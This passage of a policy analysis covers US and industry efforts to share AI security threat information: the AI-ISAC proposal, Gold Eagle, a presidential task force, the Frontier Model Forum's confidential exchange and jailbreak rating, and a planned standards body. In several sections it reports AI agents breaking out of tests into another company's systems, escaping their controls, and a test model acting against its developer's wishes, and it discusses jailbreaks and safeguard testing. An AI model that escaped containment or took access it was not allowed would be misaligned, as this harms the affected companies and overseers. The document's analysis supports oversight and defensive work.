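Two real cases illustrate the kind of event CISA had in mind. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, had misconfigured its password-protected code repository so that outsiders could register accounts and get in. In the other case, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Some developers who installed a test version in December 2022 got the attackers' package, which copied data from their computers.

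No AI model misbehaved in either case. Any software company could have suffered the same failures, and the existing ISACs would have known how to handle them. The examples are much less useful to a developer whose own agent breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face 18 months later.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates to the playbook. The agency now keeps the press release with that promise in an archive of material that "may not reflect current policy or programs". The label applies to the press release, so it doesn't prove that CISA has dropped the playbook.

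### The AI-ISAC proposal

The White House proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The centre would share intelligence about AI security threats among the critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, finance and health care.

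Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the centre would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Its members would therefore have to trust companies outside their own industry. Members of an ordinary ISAC run similar businesses, so a warning that matters to one usually matters to the rest. A power company and a chatbot developer have little in common beyond the risk that somebody might use the developer's model to attack the power company.

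The plan was still at an early stage on February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described it at an industry conference. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen called it "a pre-decisional memo" that was still moving through the government. Officials were considering several options, had no timeline, and had not decided how to divide leadership of the centre between industry and government.

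Andersen also said that the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had, and that it feared a badly designed centre would drive the industry to create "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, was planning something similar, a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats involving AI agents.

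The government does not appear to have announced a launch date for the AI-ISAC since Andersen's talk. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security created a body with some of the same purposes but did not mention the AI-ISAC, which suggests the plan had lost priority.

### The private body with the same name

The International Association of Certified ISAOs announced a private AI-ISAC in December 2023 (EIN Presswire, *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches*, 2023), more than a year and a half before the White House published its plan. An ISAO, or information sharing and analysis organisation, is a looser group than an ISAC and need not serve a whole sector. The association launched its AI-ISAC again in October 2025.

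The private body opened long before the Action Plan and is not the centre that Andersen was discussing in 2026. The two are easy to confuse because the private body has its headquarters in an education centre at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and in 2023 it called itself a public-private initiative that included the Department of Homeland Security. It also presented its work as support for President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

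Its announcement included endorsements from employees of the freight company DHL Global Forwarding and Motorola Solutions, and from groups that serve Texas banks, credit unions and rural health providers. These organisations mostly use AI and worry about attacks on themselves. The announcement quoted nobody from a leading AI developer, so it is no evidence that the body receives early warnings from such developers. Almost any organisation can join, including universities and government agencies.

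### Are the existing centres enough?

IT-ISAC saw no need for a separate AI centre. It pointed out in 2025 that attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and nobody has founded an ISAC for either. An ISAC is valuable partly because it compares all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first, which a centre that looked only at AI could not do. Sector centres also know how an attack would affect their own industry. IT-ISAC added that federal agencies can already share any intelligence they have about AI threats through existing channels.

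IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still convincing for cases where criminals use AI as a tool. A hospital that receives a fraudulent email needs to block the sender and warn its staff, and it makes little difference whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

The argument is weaker when the danger starts inside an AI company. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos 5 model because of the model's hacking ability. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) used this episode to propose an AI threat fusion centre, where the government and others would combine what they know. A bank can tell its ISAC about an attack it has suffered, but only the developer and its testers know what an unreleased model can do. The developer is also the one that has to repair a model's safeguards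 if an attacker finds a way around them.

IT-ISAC could meet part of this need with a special group for frontier developers. The developers would have to be willing to tell the group about their unreleased models, and the other members would have to accept that some of this information could not be shared further.

### What the government built in 2026

The order on AI security that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up two voluntary ways for companies and the government to exchange information. The task force announced in October is planning another.

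| Arrangement | Lead agencies | Participants | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models, June order | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA | Developers that volunteer | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities; the government's assessments of them, where appropriate |
| Gold Eagle, launched July 14 | Treasury, CISA, Defense Department | AI developers and operators of essential services | Software flaws, checks on them, repair priorities and patches |
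| Super Intelligence Force, announced October 4 | Director of National Intelligence, with three other officials | Senior officials, who deal with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil-society groups | Planned: early warnings from developers about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

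The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a major developer can decline to take part, that the definition may leave out dangerous models, and that 30 days may be too short to find problems. Developers that do take part may face searching questions about how they built and trained their models.

CAISI has no role in the order, although it was already testing models and the Action Plan had made it a partner in the AI-ISAC. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI had announced new testing agreements with companies and was then told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. The Commerce Department still has some role, because the lead agencies must consult several agencies, including CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

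### How Gold Eagle works

Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Defense Department, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates. The government created it because AI models can now find very large numbers of software flaws. Several companies may find the same flaw without knowing that others have found it, while nobody checks other important programs.

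Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use for patient records. The developer reports it to the clearinghouse, whose staff check that it is real and that nobody has already reported it. They then rank it against the other flaws waiting for repair. Once the program's maker has written a patch, they help get the patch to the hospitals. An ISAC usually warns its members about attacks that have begun, whereas Gold Eagle is meant to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them.

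National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the participants include developers of open-source models, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Including them makes sense because attackers can run a downloaded model without any company watching. Cairncross did not name any of them, so outsiders can't judge how complete the membership is.

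The White House announced at the launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in flaws "from across industries and sectors", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and had begun to rank patches, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. These statements show that the clearinghouse had started work, but the number of flaws repaired, and how quickly they were repaired, would be better evidence of its value.

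The clearinghouse may be short of money, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for the 2027 fiscal year. A list of unrepaired flaws in American hospitals and power stations would also be very useful to a hostile government, and the Service warned that attackers might target federal systems that hold so much sensitive information.

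Gold Eagle brings together mostly the same companies that the AI-ISAC was supposed to serve, but it has the narrower job of dealing with software flaws. A developer that learned of a new way to prompt chatbots into ignoring their safeguards would have no obvious reason to report it there.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force a few days after the White House accord with six AI companies, and named it using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief. The vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry,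 2026).

At its first meeting, on October 15, the group set itself a 120-day deadline, which falls in mid-February 2027. It set up committees on reporting and response, led by Michael; on critical infrastructure, led by Kupor; and on law enforcement and responsibility, led by Ferguson. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate working group on carrying out the accord, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

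Michael's committee comes closest to the work of an AI-ISAC, because it is supposed to design a regular way for AI laboratories to tell the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Companies would mainly report to officials, whereas in an ISAC they mainly warn one another. Other laboratories may share the same weakness, so it matters whether the government would pass the warnings on to them.

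The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak remedies or a refusal to accept responsibility. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

The FTC's head of enforcement helps lead the body that wants companies to report their failures, so a company's lawyers will ask whether a frank report could become evidence against the company. The administration has also shown that it will act on what it learns about a model. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

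Officials could reply that leaving the timing to companies has worked badly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further cases in which agents had escaped their controls. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

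Aviation offers one way to combine candid reporting with enforcement. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. An AI equivalent would put the reporting office outside the enforcement agencies, which could still investigate serious harm by their own means.

### The missing agency

CISA has no visible place in the task force. Geller noted its absence the day after Trump's announcement, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), Geller reported experts' warnings that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

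CISA had already lost influence. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Barack Obama, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it now lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Easterly, who had left government by then, wanted the agency to work with frontier laboratories, software vendors and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws.

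The criticism is fair, because CISA has long-standing contacts with the companies that run essential services, while the task force put the government's head of personnel in charge of its critical infrastructure committee. A depleted agency might not be able to lead the work, but it could introduce the people who need to talk to each other. The administration's best answer is that CISA keeps its formal roles in the June order and in Gold Eagle, but those roles concern software flaws and model testing and do not give it a say in how developers will report incidents.

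At the task force's November 12 meeting, which also dealt with infrastructure operators' legal fears, Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Reuters, relying on a statement from an administration spokesperson, did not include a draft of the standards, give a date for them, or say whether they would be compulsory.

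### Security threats or safety failures

The playbook, the AI-ISAC proposal and Gold Eagle all deal with attacks on computer systems and the flaws that make them possible. The Congressional Research Service saw the June order as part of a wider move away from AI safety, which had been more prominent under Biden. The task force may widen the scope again. Its planned risk report will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity and biological dangers. According to Stan, its first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Such a model may act against its developer's wishes without any security breach.

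A centre that handled only security would be easier to start, since companies cooperate more readily on security incidents, as McGregor argued. If the centre also demanded reports of safety failures from the beginning, it might not get reports of either kind.

Security incidents and safety failures are hard to separate because one event can be both. The Hugging Face break-in was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI, whose agents had gone beyond their test. If the centre covered only security incidents, the victim would have an obvious reason to report, but the developer might see its part as an internal matter. A workable rule would cover any case in which an AI system gains access it was not supposed to have, whether or not anyone intended it.

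### Who may join

A small group of frontier developers could discuss unreleased models freely, and each member would know who had received a secret. But hospitals and power companies would have to rely on others to pass on warnings. A centre open to everyone would warn them directly, though it would also bring leaks and members who receive information without sharing any. CISA's playbook is written for both developers and adopters, and Gold Eagle also includes both groups.

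One compromise would be to share full warnings with an inner group of developers and send a wider group of operators a version without the sensitive details. Banks already share some information this way using the Traffic Light Protocol. Developers of open models would need to be in the inner group, because they cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded it and so have the most to gain from hearing about a danger before release.

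### Should AI become a critical-infrastructure sector?

The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the argument that many services depend on a handful of foundation models, so a single attack could affect several sectors at once. Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centres showed that the buildings are vulnerable too.

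Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence. It could also give AI a recognised body of sector leaders, which an AI-ISAC would need to join the National Council of ISACs.

ARI defines the sector very broadly, to include models and their weights, the systems that evaluate them, data centres, chips, and the platforms that serve models to users. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that this definition captured many critical industries. He expected at least frontier models to gain protection eventually, but thought an existing sector such as information technology might cover them. He also noted that the space and cloud-computing industries had requested similar designations.

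Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, preferred CISA because its work already crosses many sectors and it manages eight of them. CISA is less likely to be chosen now than when it wrote its playbook, because the Treasury has a leading role in Gold Eagle and the Defense Department has one in incident reporting.

The designation could also bring reporting duties. A 2022 law will require many organisations in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency's rule takes effect. CISA was still preparing that rule in February 2026. Some AI companies may be covered by the law anyway as information technology firms, but a separate AI sector would make it harder for a frontier developer to argue that the law does not apply to it.

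## The Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement

Six American developers opened a channel for sharing warnings about their own models while the government's AI-ISAC was still a plan. They run it through the Frontier Model Forum, which also publishes advice on managing severe risks and funds outside research. The channel is confidential, so most public information about it comes from the Forum.

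### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 and invited other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. These six companies were still the only members in June 2026, without xAI, which builds frontier models and later signed the White House accord.

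Besides showing technical ability, an applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research, including evaluations of its models. Members must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

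Partnership on AI requires less of its partners than the Forum does of its members, since partners need not adopt any of the Partnership's recommendations. But the Forum's published criteria cover admission and don't mention later checks. A company could meet the criterion on safety reviews with a process that can stop a release, even if it has never stopped one.

The Forum is small. Its first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024 and lists $2.0 million in membership dues and $1.03 million in spending, about a fifth of it on lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. Membership had grown from four companies to six, so both the $2.0 million and the $3 million would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company. Partnership on AI, which has far more members, had about three times as much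 revenue in 2024.

Each voting member appoints one director to oversee the Forum. Four of the six directors listed in the annual report worked in policy or public affairs, jobs that involve presenting their companies to governments. They included Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Technical staff take part through working groups.

The Forum admits only frontier developers in order to bring together the teams that can fix the models. If a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) works on several chatbots, the engineers who maintain those chatbots can act on a warning at once, while a university or consumer group could only pass it on. A small membership also makes leaks less likely. But a developer outside the group may have the same weakness and not hear about it.

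### What members may tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum made the agreement public on March 28, 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after all its members had signed. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information, shown here with invented examples.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
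|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Rewording a question in a certain way gets chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | A criminal group uses stolen staff passwords to search for a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Tests show that an unreleased model can plan and carry out an attack on a water utility |

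An ordinary ISAC already handles warnings similar to those in the second row. The warnings in the third row are the most unusual because they have to come from the developers. The Forum lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern, which seems to cover an agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers.

The agreement lets member companies exchange information in these categories, and each decides for itself what to share, if anything. At first only members could receive the information. In February 2026 the Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

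The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, is the most detailed public account of the rules. It lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing tests, detecting misuse and planning for incidents. For example, if OpenAI shares prompts that defeat its safeguards, Anthropic is allowed to test its own models on them and generate synthetic training examples to fix the same weakness, but not to use the prompts to make a product more attractive.

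This restriction will be hard to enforce when the information concerns a model's abilities. Once a laboratory learns that a rival's unreleased model can do something new, its managers can't forget that it is possible when they plan their research. Members therefore have a commercial reason to withhold the third kind of information or send it late.

The Forum has also built what it calls legal and technical architecture to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. It has not published the agreement. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that without the full text it was impossible to tell how the companies would enforce it, "if at all". The same person was glad the Forum existed, and thought laboratories might share with one another sensitive safety research that their lawyers would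 never let them publish.

### Whether governments are told

The agreement gives governments no automatic right to the warnings. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners", almost three years after its founders gave it the task of building channels among companies, governments and others. Officials do know roughly how the system works, since the US standards agency NIST hosts the Forum's slides about it, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*.

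Members can also go to the government on their own. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director since 2023, told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026 that many frontier developers already had voluntary channels to federal agencies, including CAISI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). But an official who hears from each company separately may not learn that three of them have found the same flaw. The Forum is better placed to notice this, which is a good argument for connecting it directly to the government.

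### Signs of use

The Forum has not published how many warnings its members have exchanged. In the February update, it reported only that they had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Three months later, it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but did not describe any.

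Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI issued reports on people misusing its models. These cases show that the Forum could reach the right people quickly. But both companies were making the material public anyway, so the cases provide little evidence about whether members will share embarrassing information.

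The agreement has also produced shared material on "dual-use prompts", questions that either an honest scientist or a criminal might ask. The Frontier Model Forum says the material covers biology and hacking, and includes advice on how models should answer and datasets for testing them. The Forum planned to say more about this material later in 2026, but it considers some of the tools it hopes to develop too sensitive to publish.

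The best-known report of companies using this channel is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). It cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which gives it much of the other model's ability at far lower cost. It is adversarial when somebody does it on a large scale against the provider's terms of service.

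The Forum's own statements are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. The Forum had issued a brief on adversarial distillation that February. In June, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said this would help most with distillation. He did not tell the subcommittee that members were exchanging evidence of distillation.

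Such an exchange has a safety rationale. Distillation copies what a model can do without copying its safeguards, and if the copier then releases the new model openly, anybody can misuse it. The companies also have an obvious commercial interest, because a cheap copy takes their customers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai referred to a "so-called" risk and quoted OpenAI's complaint about rivals "repackaging American innovation", which is the language of a trade dispute. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the most visible use of the channel is one the companies already had a commercial reason to want, so it is weak evidence that they would share a warning that helped a competitor and put them at a disadvantage.

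### How the Forum writes its advice

By August 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The briefs usually come before the reports. In biology, for example, the Forum's staff met every two months with experts from inside and outside the member companies, and drew on the discussions for three briefs. One, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into what a company should publish, what it should disclose only to trusted experts, and what it should keep private. Another describes an emerging consensus among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for more tests or stronger safeguards.

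The technical reports explain how to implement a "frontier AI framework", the Forum's name for the protocols that companies began publishing in 2023. Four reports, published between April and August 2025, cover testing capabilities, setting thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. The fifth, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), applies the method to hacking. By then, all six members had published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

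A framework has four main steps:

1. The company identifies a severe risk, such as an attack on a power grid.
2. It sets an "enabling capability threshold", the level of ability at which a model could enable serious harm if the company added no further safeguards.
3. It tests the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, the company adds safeguards.

A developer might set its threshold at a model that lets a moderately skilled hacker shut down a small water utility. It could begin testing with an automated benchmark, a fixed set of hacking tasks that a computer can score. Such benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are becoming too easy for the best models. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark. If every leading model gets full marks on a test, the test can no longer show which of them is more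 dangerous. The developer could then have experts attack a realistic copy of a utility's network with the model's help. It could also run an uplift study, which compares how far people get with and without the model.

The developer still has to choose what to compare the model with. The new model will probably seem to add a lot of danger if the control group can use only a search engine, and much less if the group can use last year's model. A company that always compares against last year's model could release a series of models, each only slightly riskier than the last, and never reach its threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question on which companies might usefully adopt a common practice.

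Safeguards are similarly unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, for instance by doing AI research unaided. It describes the controls that members use or are studying, along with their known limitations, which is useful to a developer choosing between them. But it only describes current practice at six companies and does not require any of them to change.

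Some of the Forum's security advice is easier to check. Meserole told Congress that an AI agent is most likely to leak private data when it can read that data, take in material from untrusted sources and send messages outside the company. He suggested that no single agent should have all three abilities in riskier uses, but conceded that this restriction makes agents less useful. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether a company follows it.

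### Rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* defines a jailbreak as a reproducible technique, so a single prompt that works by chance does not count.

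Assessors score each jailbreak on four measures: how much ability an attacker gains, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easily somebody can use it, and how easily somebody else could discover it. A trick that works on the first try and makes a model write functioning attack software would rank near the top, while one that takes a specialist two weeks and yields only textbook material would rank near the bottom, and the company could leave it until later.

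This scoring system is more exact than anything in Partnership on AI's release guidance. It could also make the private channel more useful, since a member that receives fifty jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. Its value depends on whether different assessors reach similar scores, which the Forum has not yet tested properly. The announcement sets no deadline for fixing jailbreaks with high scores, whereas FS-ISAC advises banks to fix serious flaws within hours or days.

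### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern and Packard foundations) set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research. The fund totals $12 million, four times the Forum's yearly revenue.

The AI Safety Fund has made two main rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. The second, in November 2025, gave over $5.2 million to 11 more for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

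One grant went to SecureBio, whose Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images. Doing well should take more than textbook knowledge, and a model that can tell a researcher why an experiment failed could also help someone with worse intentions. Companies, regulators and academics can all use the test. Nemesys Insights, another recipient, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with a bacterial attack. At the end of 2025 it had not yet released them, pending a review of whether the prompts themselves would be dangerous.

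These tests may be the Forum's most useful product, because outsiders can run them without trusting a company's account of its own model. But the fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association now runs the grants for research that might embarrass them. It intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems. Giving a panel of outside scientists the final say over those projects would make the fund more independent at little expense.

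### Drafting with and without outsiders

Partnership on AI and the Forum have both written advice on testing and releasing powerful models, and several companies belong to both.

| | Partnership on AI's release guidance | Frontier Model Forum's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff and a working group, about half of it from companies | Staff and members' experts, with outside specialists on some subjects |
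| Time taken | A year to draft, another to revise | Five technical reports in ten months |
| Public comment | Twelve weeks | About six weeks for the jailbreak ratings |
| Who has formal control | A board with equal numbers from companies and non-profits | A board of company representatives |
| Named participants | The whole working group | Directors, but not the working groups |

The Forum is fast partly because its subject is narrower. It doesn't deal with data workers' pay or the environment, on which members of a mixed body are more likely to disagree. It could also build its technical reports on briefs it had already written. A stronger argument than speed for letting companies draft among themselves is that they can use confidential information. The advice on dual-use prompts came out of the confidential exchange, and no company would have supplied that material to a committee that included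 journalists and competitors' critics.

Outsiders can advise the Forum. Biosafety experts attend its meetings, and anyone may comment on the jailbreak ratings until December 21, 2026. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members", so the companies still make the decision.

That arrangement is reasonable for a scoring system, where the question is mostly technical, but much harder to defend for thresholds. Engineers have no special authority on how much added risk of a biological attack people should accept in return for a better chatbot, because that is a question about other people's safety. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such trade-offs require "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input", but its own structure provides very little of either.

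Including outsiders doesn't automatically make a body do better. Partnership on AI included them and still produced guidance with no numerical thresholds. In the most promising division of labour, a legislature or a body with public members would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the companies would work out how to measure it.

### The case for secrecy, and its limits

The Forum defends its narrow, closed exchange by arguing that companies will stop sharing if they expect to be penalized for it. It distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event. If voluntary sharing triggered reporting duties, it argues, companies would "rationally limit what they share". It wants governments to define reportable incidents precisely and to leave near misses and early signs of trouble to voluntary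 channels.

The early history of the ISACs supports the point about fear, and a regulator that received every odd test result would soon stop reading them. But the companies that would have to report serious incidents also benefit from a narrow definition of them. An AI agent that nearly escapes its test environment is a near miss, and a government may need to hear about it before the next model is released.

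The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. This concern is fair and easy to accommodate, since a developer could send a short notice within a few days and a full analysis some weeks later.

More broadly, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, since building on trusted relationships would be faster. He had begun by promising not to advocate specific policies, and the Forum has a rule against lobbying, but this advice would protect the Forum's own position. It is good advice for developers, because a second private channel for the same six companies would add little. It does much less for a hospital or a small water utility, which cannot join the Forum and must rely on someone else to pass on a member's warning.

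The Forum could keep the contents of warnings secret and still be open about the system for sharing them. It could publish its agreement with any sensitive technical parts removed, and report each year how many warnings members sent, how many of the six sent at least one, and how long the recipients took to fix the flaws. These figures would not help an attacker, but they would show whether members use the channel regularly or mostly when their commercial interests are at stake.

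## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, three members of the Frontier Model Forum (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) were planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would do more than publish advice and pass on warnings, setting standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. OpenAI has confirmed only that the three companies are working on a standards body. The name, the functions and the candidates for the top posts come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, and Stan, who relayed their account, had not verified it.

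### From a federal proposal to a private plan

The plan grew out of complaints about how the government was treating new models. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

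On July 14, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body under federal oversight, paid for mostly by the industry. It would work like this:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and tests agents for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
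4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical flaws.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

At first, the laboratories would help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that a majority of the board should be independent and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year.

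The heads of the other two laboratories held similar views. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a detailed position within five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differed mainly over who should hold the power. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block an unsafe model.

The administration was already considering something close to Hassabis's plan. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the story, reprinted as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal and President Trump had not yet seen it. Its supporters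 hoped to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking as well as developers who wanted predictable rules. They had not made clear what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it, or how the SEC would handle companies that were not yet publicly traded.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By August 28 the order had reportedly stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). A week later, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) described two options for the regulator still under consideration, neither of them a government agency.

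The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. On September 15 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, confirmed the joint work, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on another Chinese financial site. On September 24 The Information reported the plan for SAFA, which at that point had no government supervisor.

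### How FINRA makes brokers comply

Hassabis, the Treasury and SAFA's planners all took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who work in securities, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

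FINRA's power comes from mandatory membership. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. For example, a hypothetical brokerage that sold risky bonds to retired customers to earn a higher commission would have had to accept FINRA's rules before it could open. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them.

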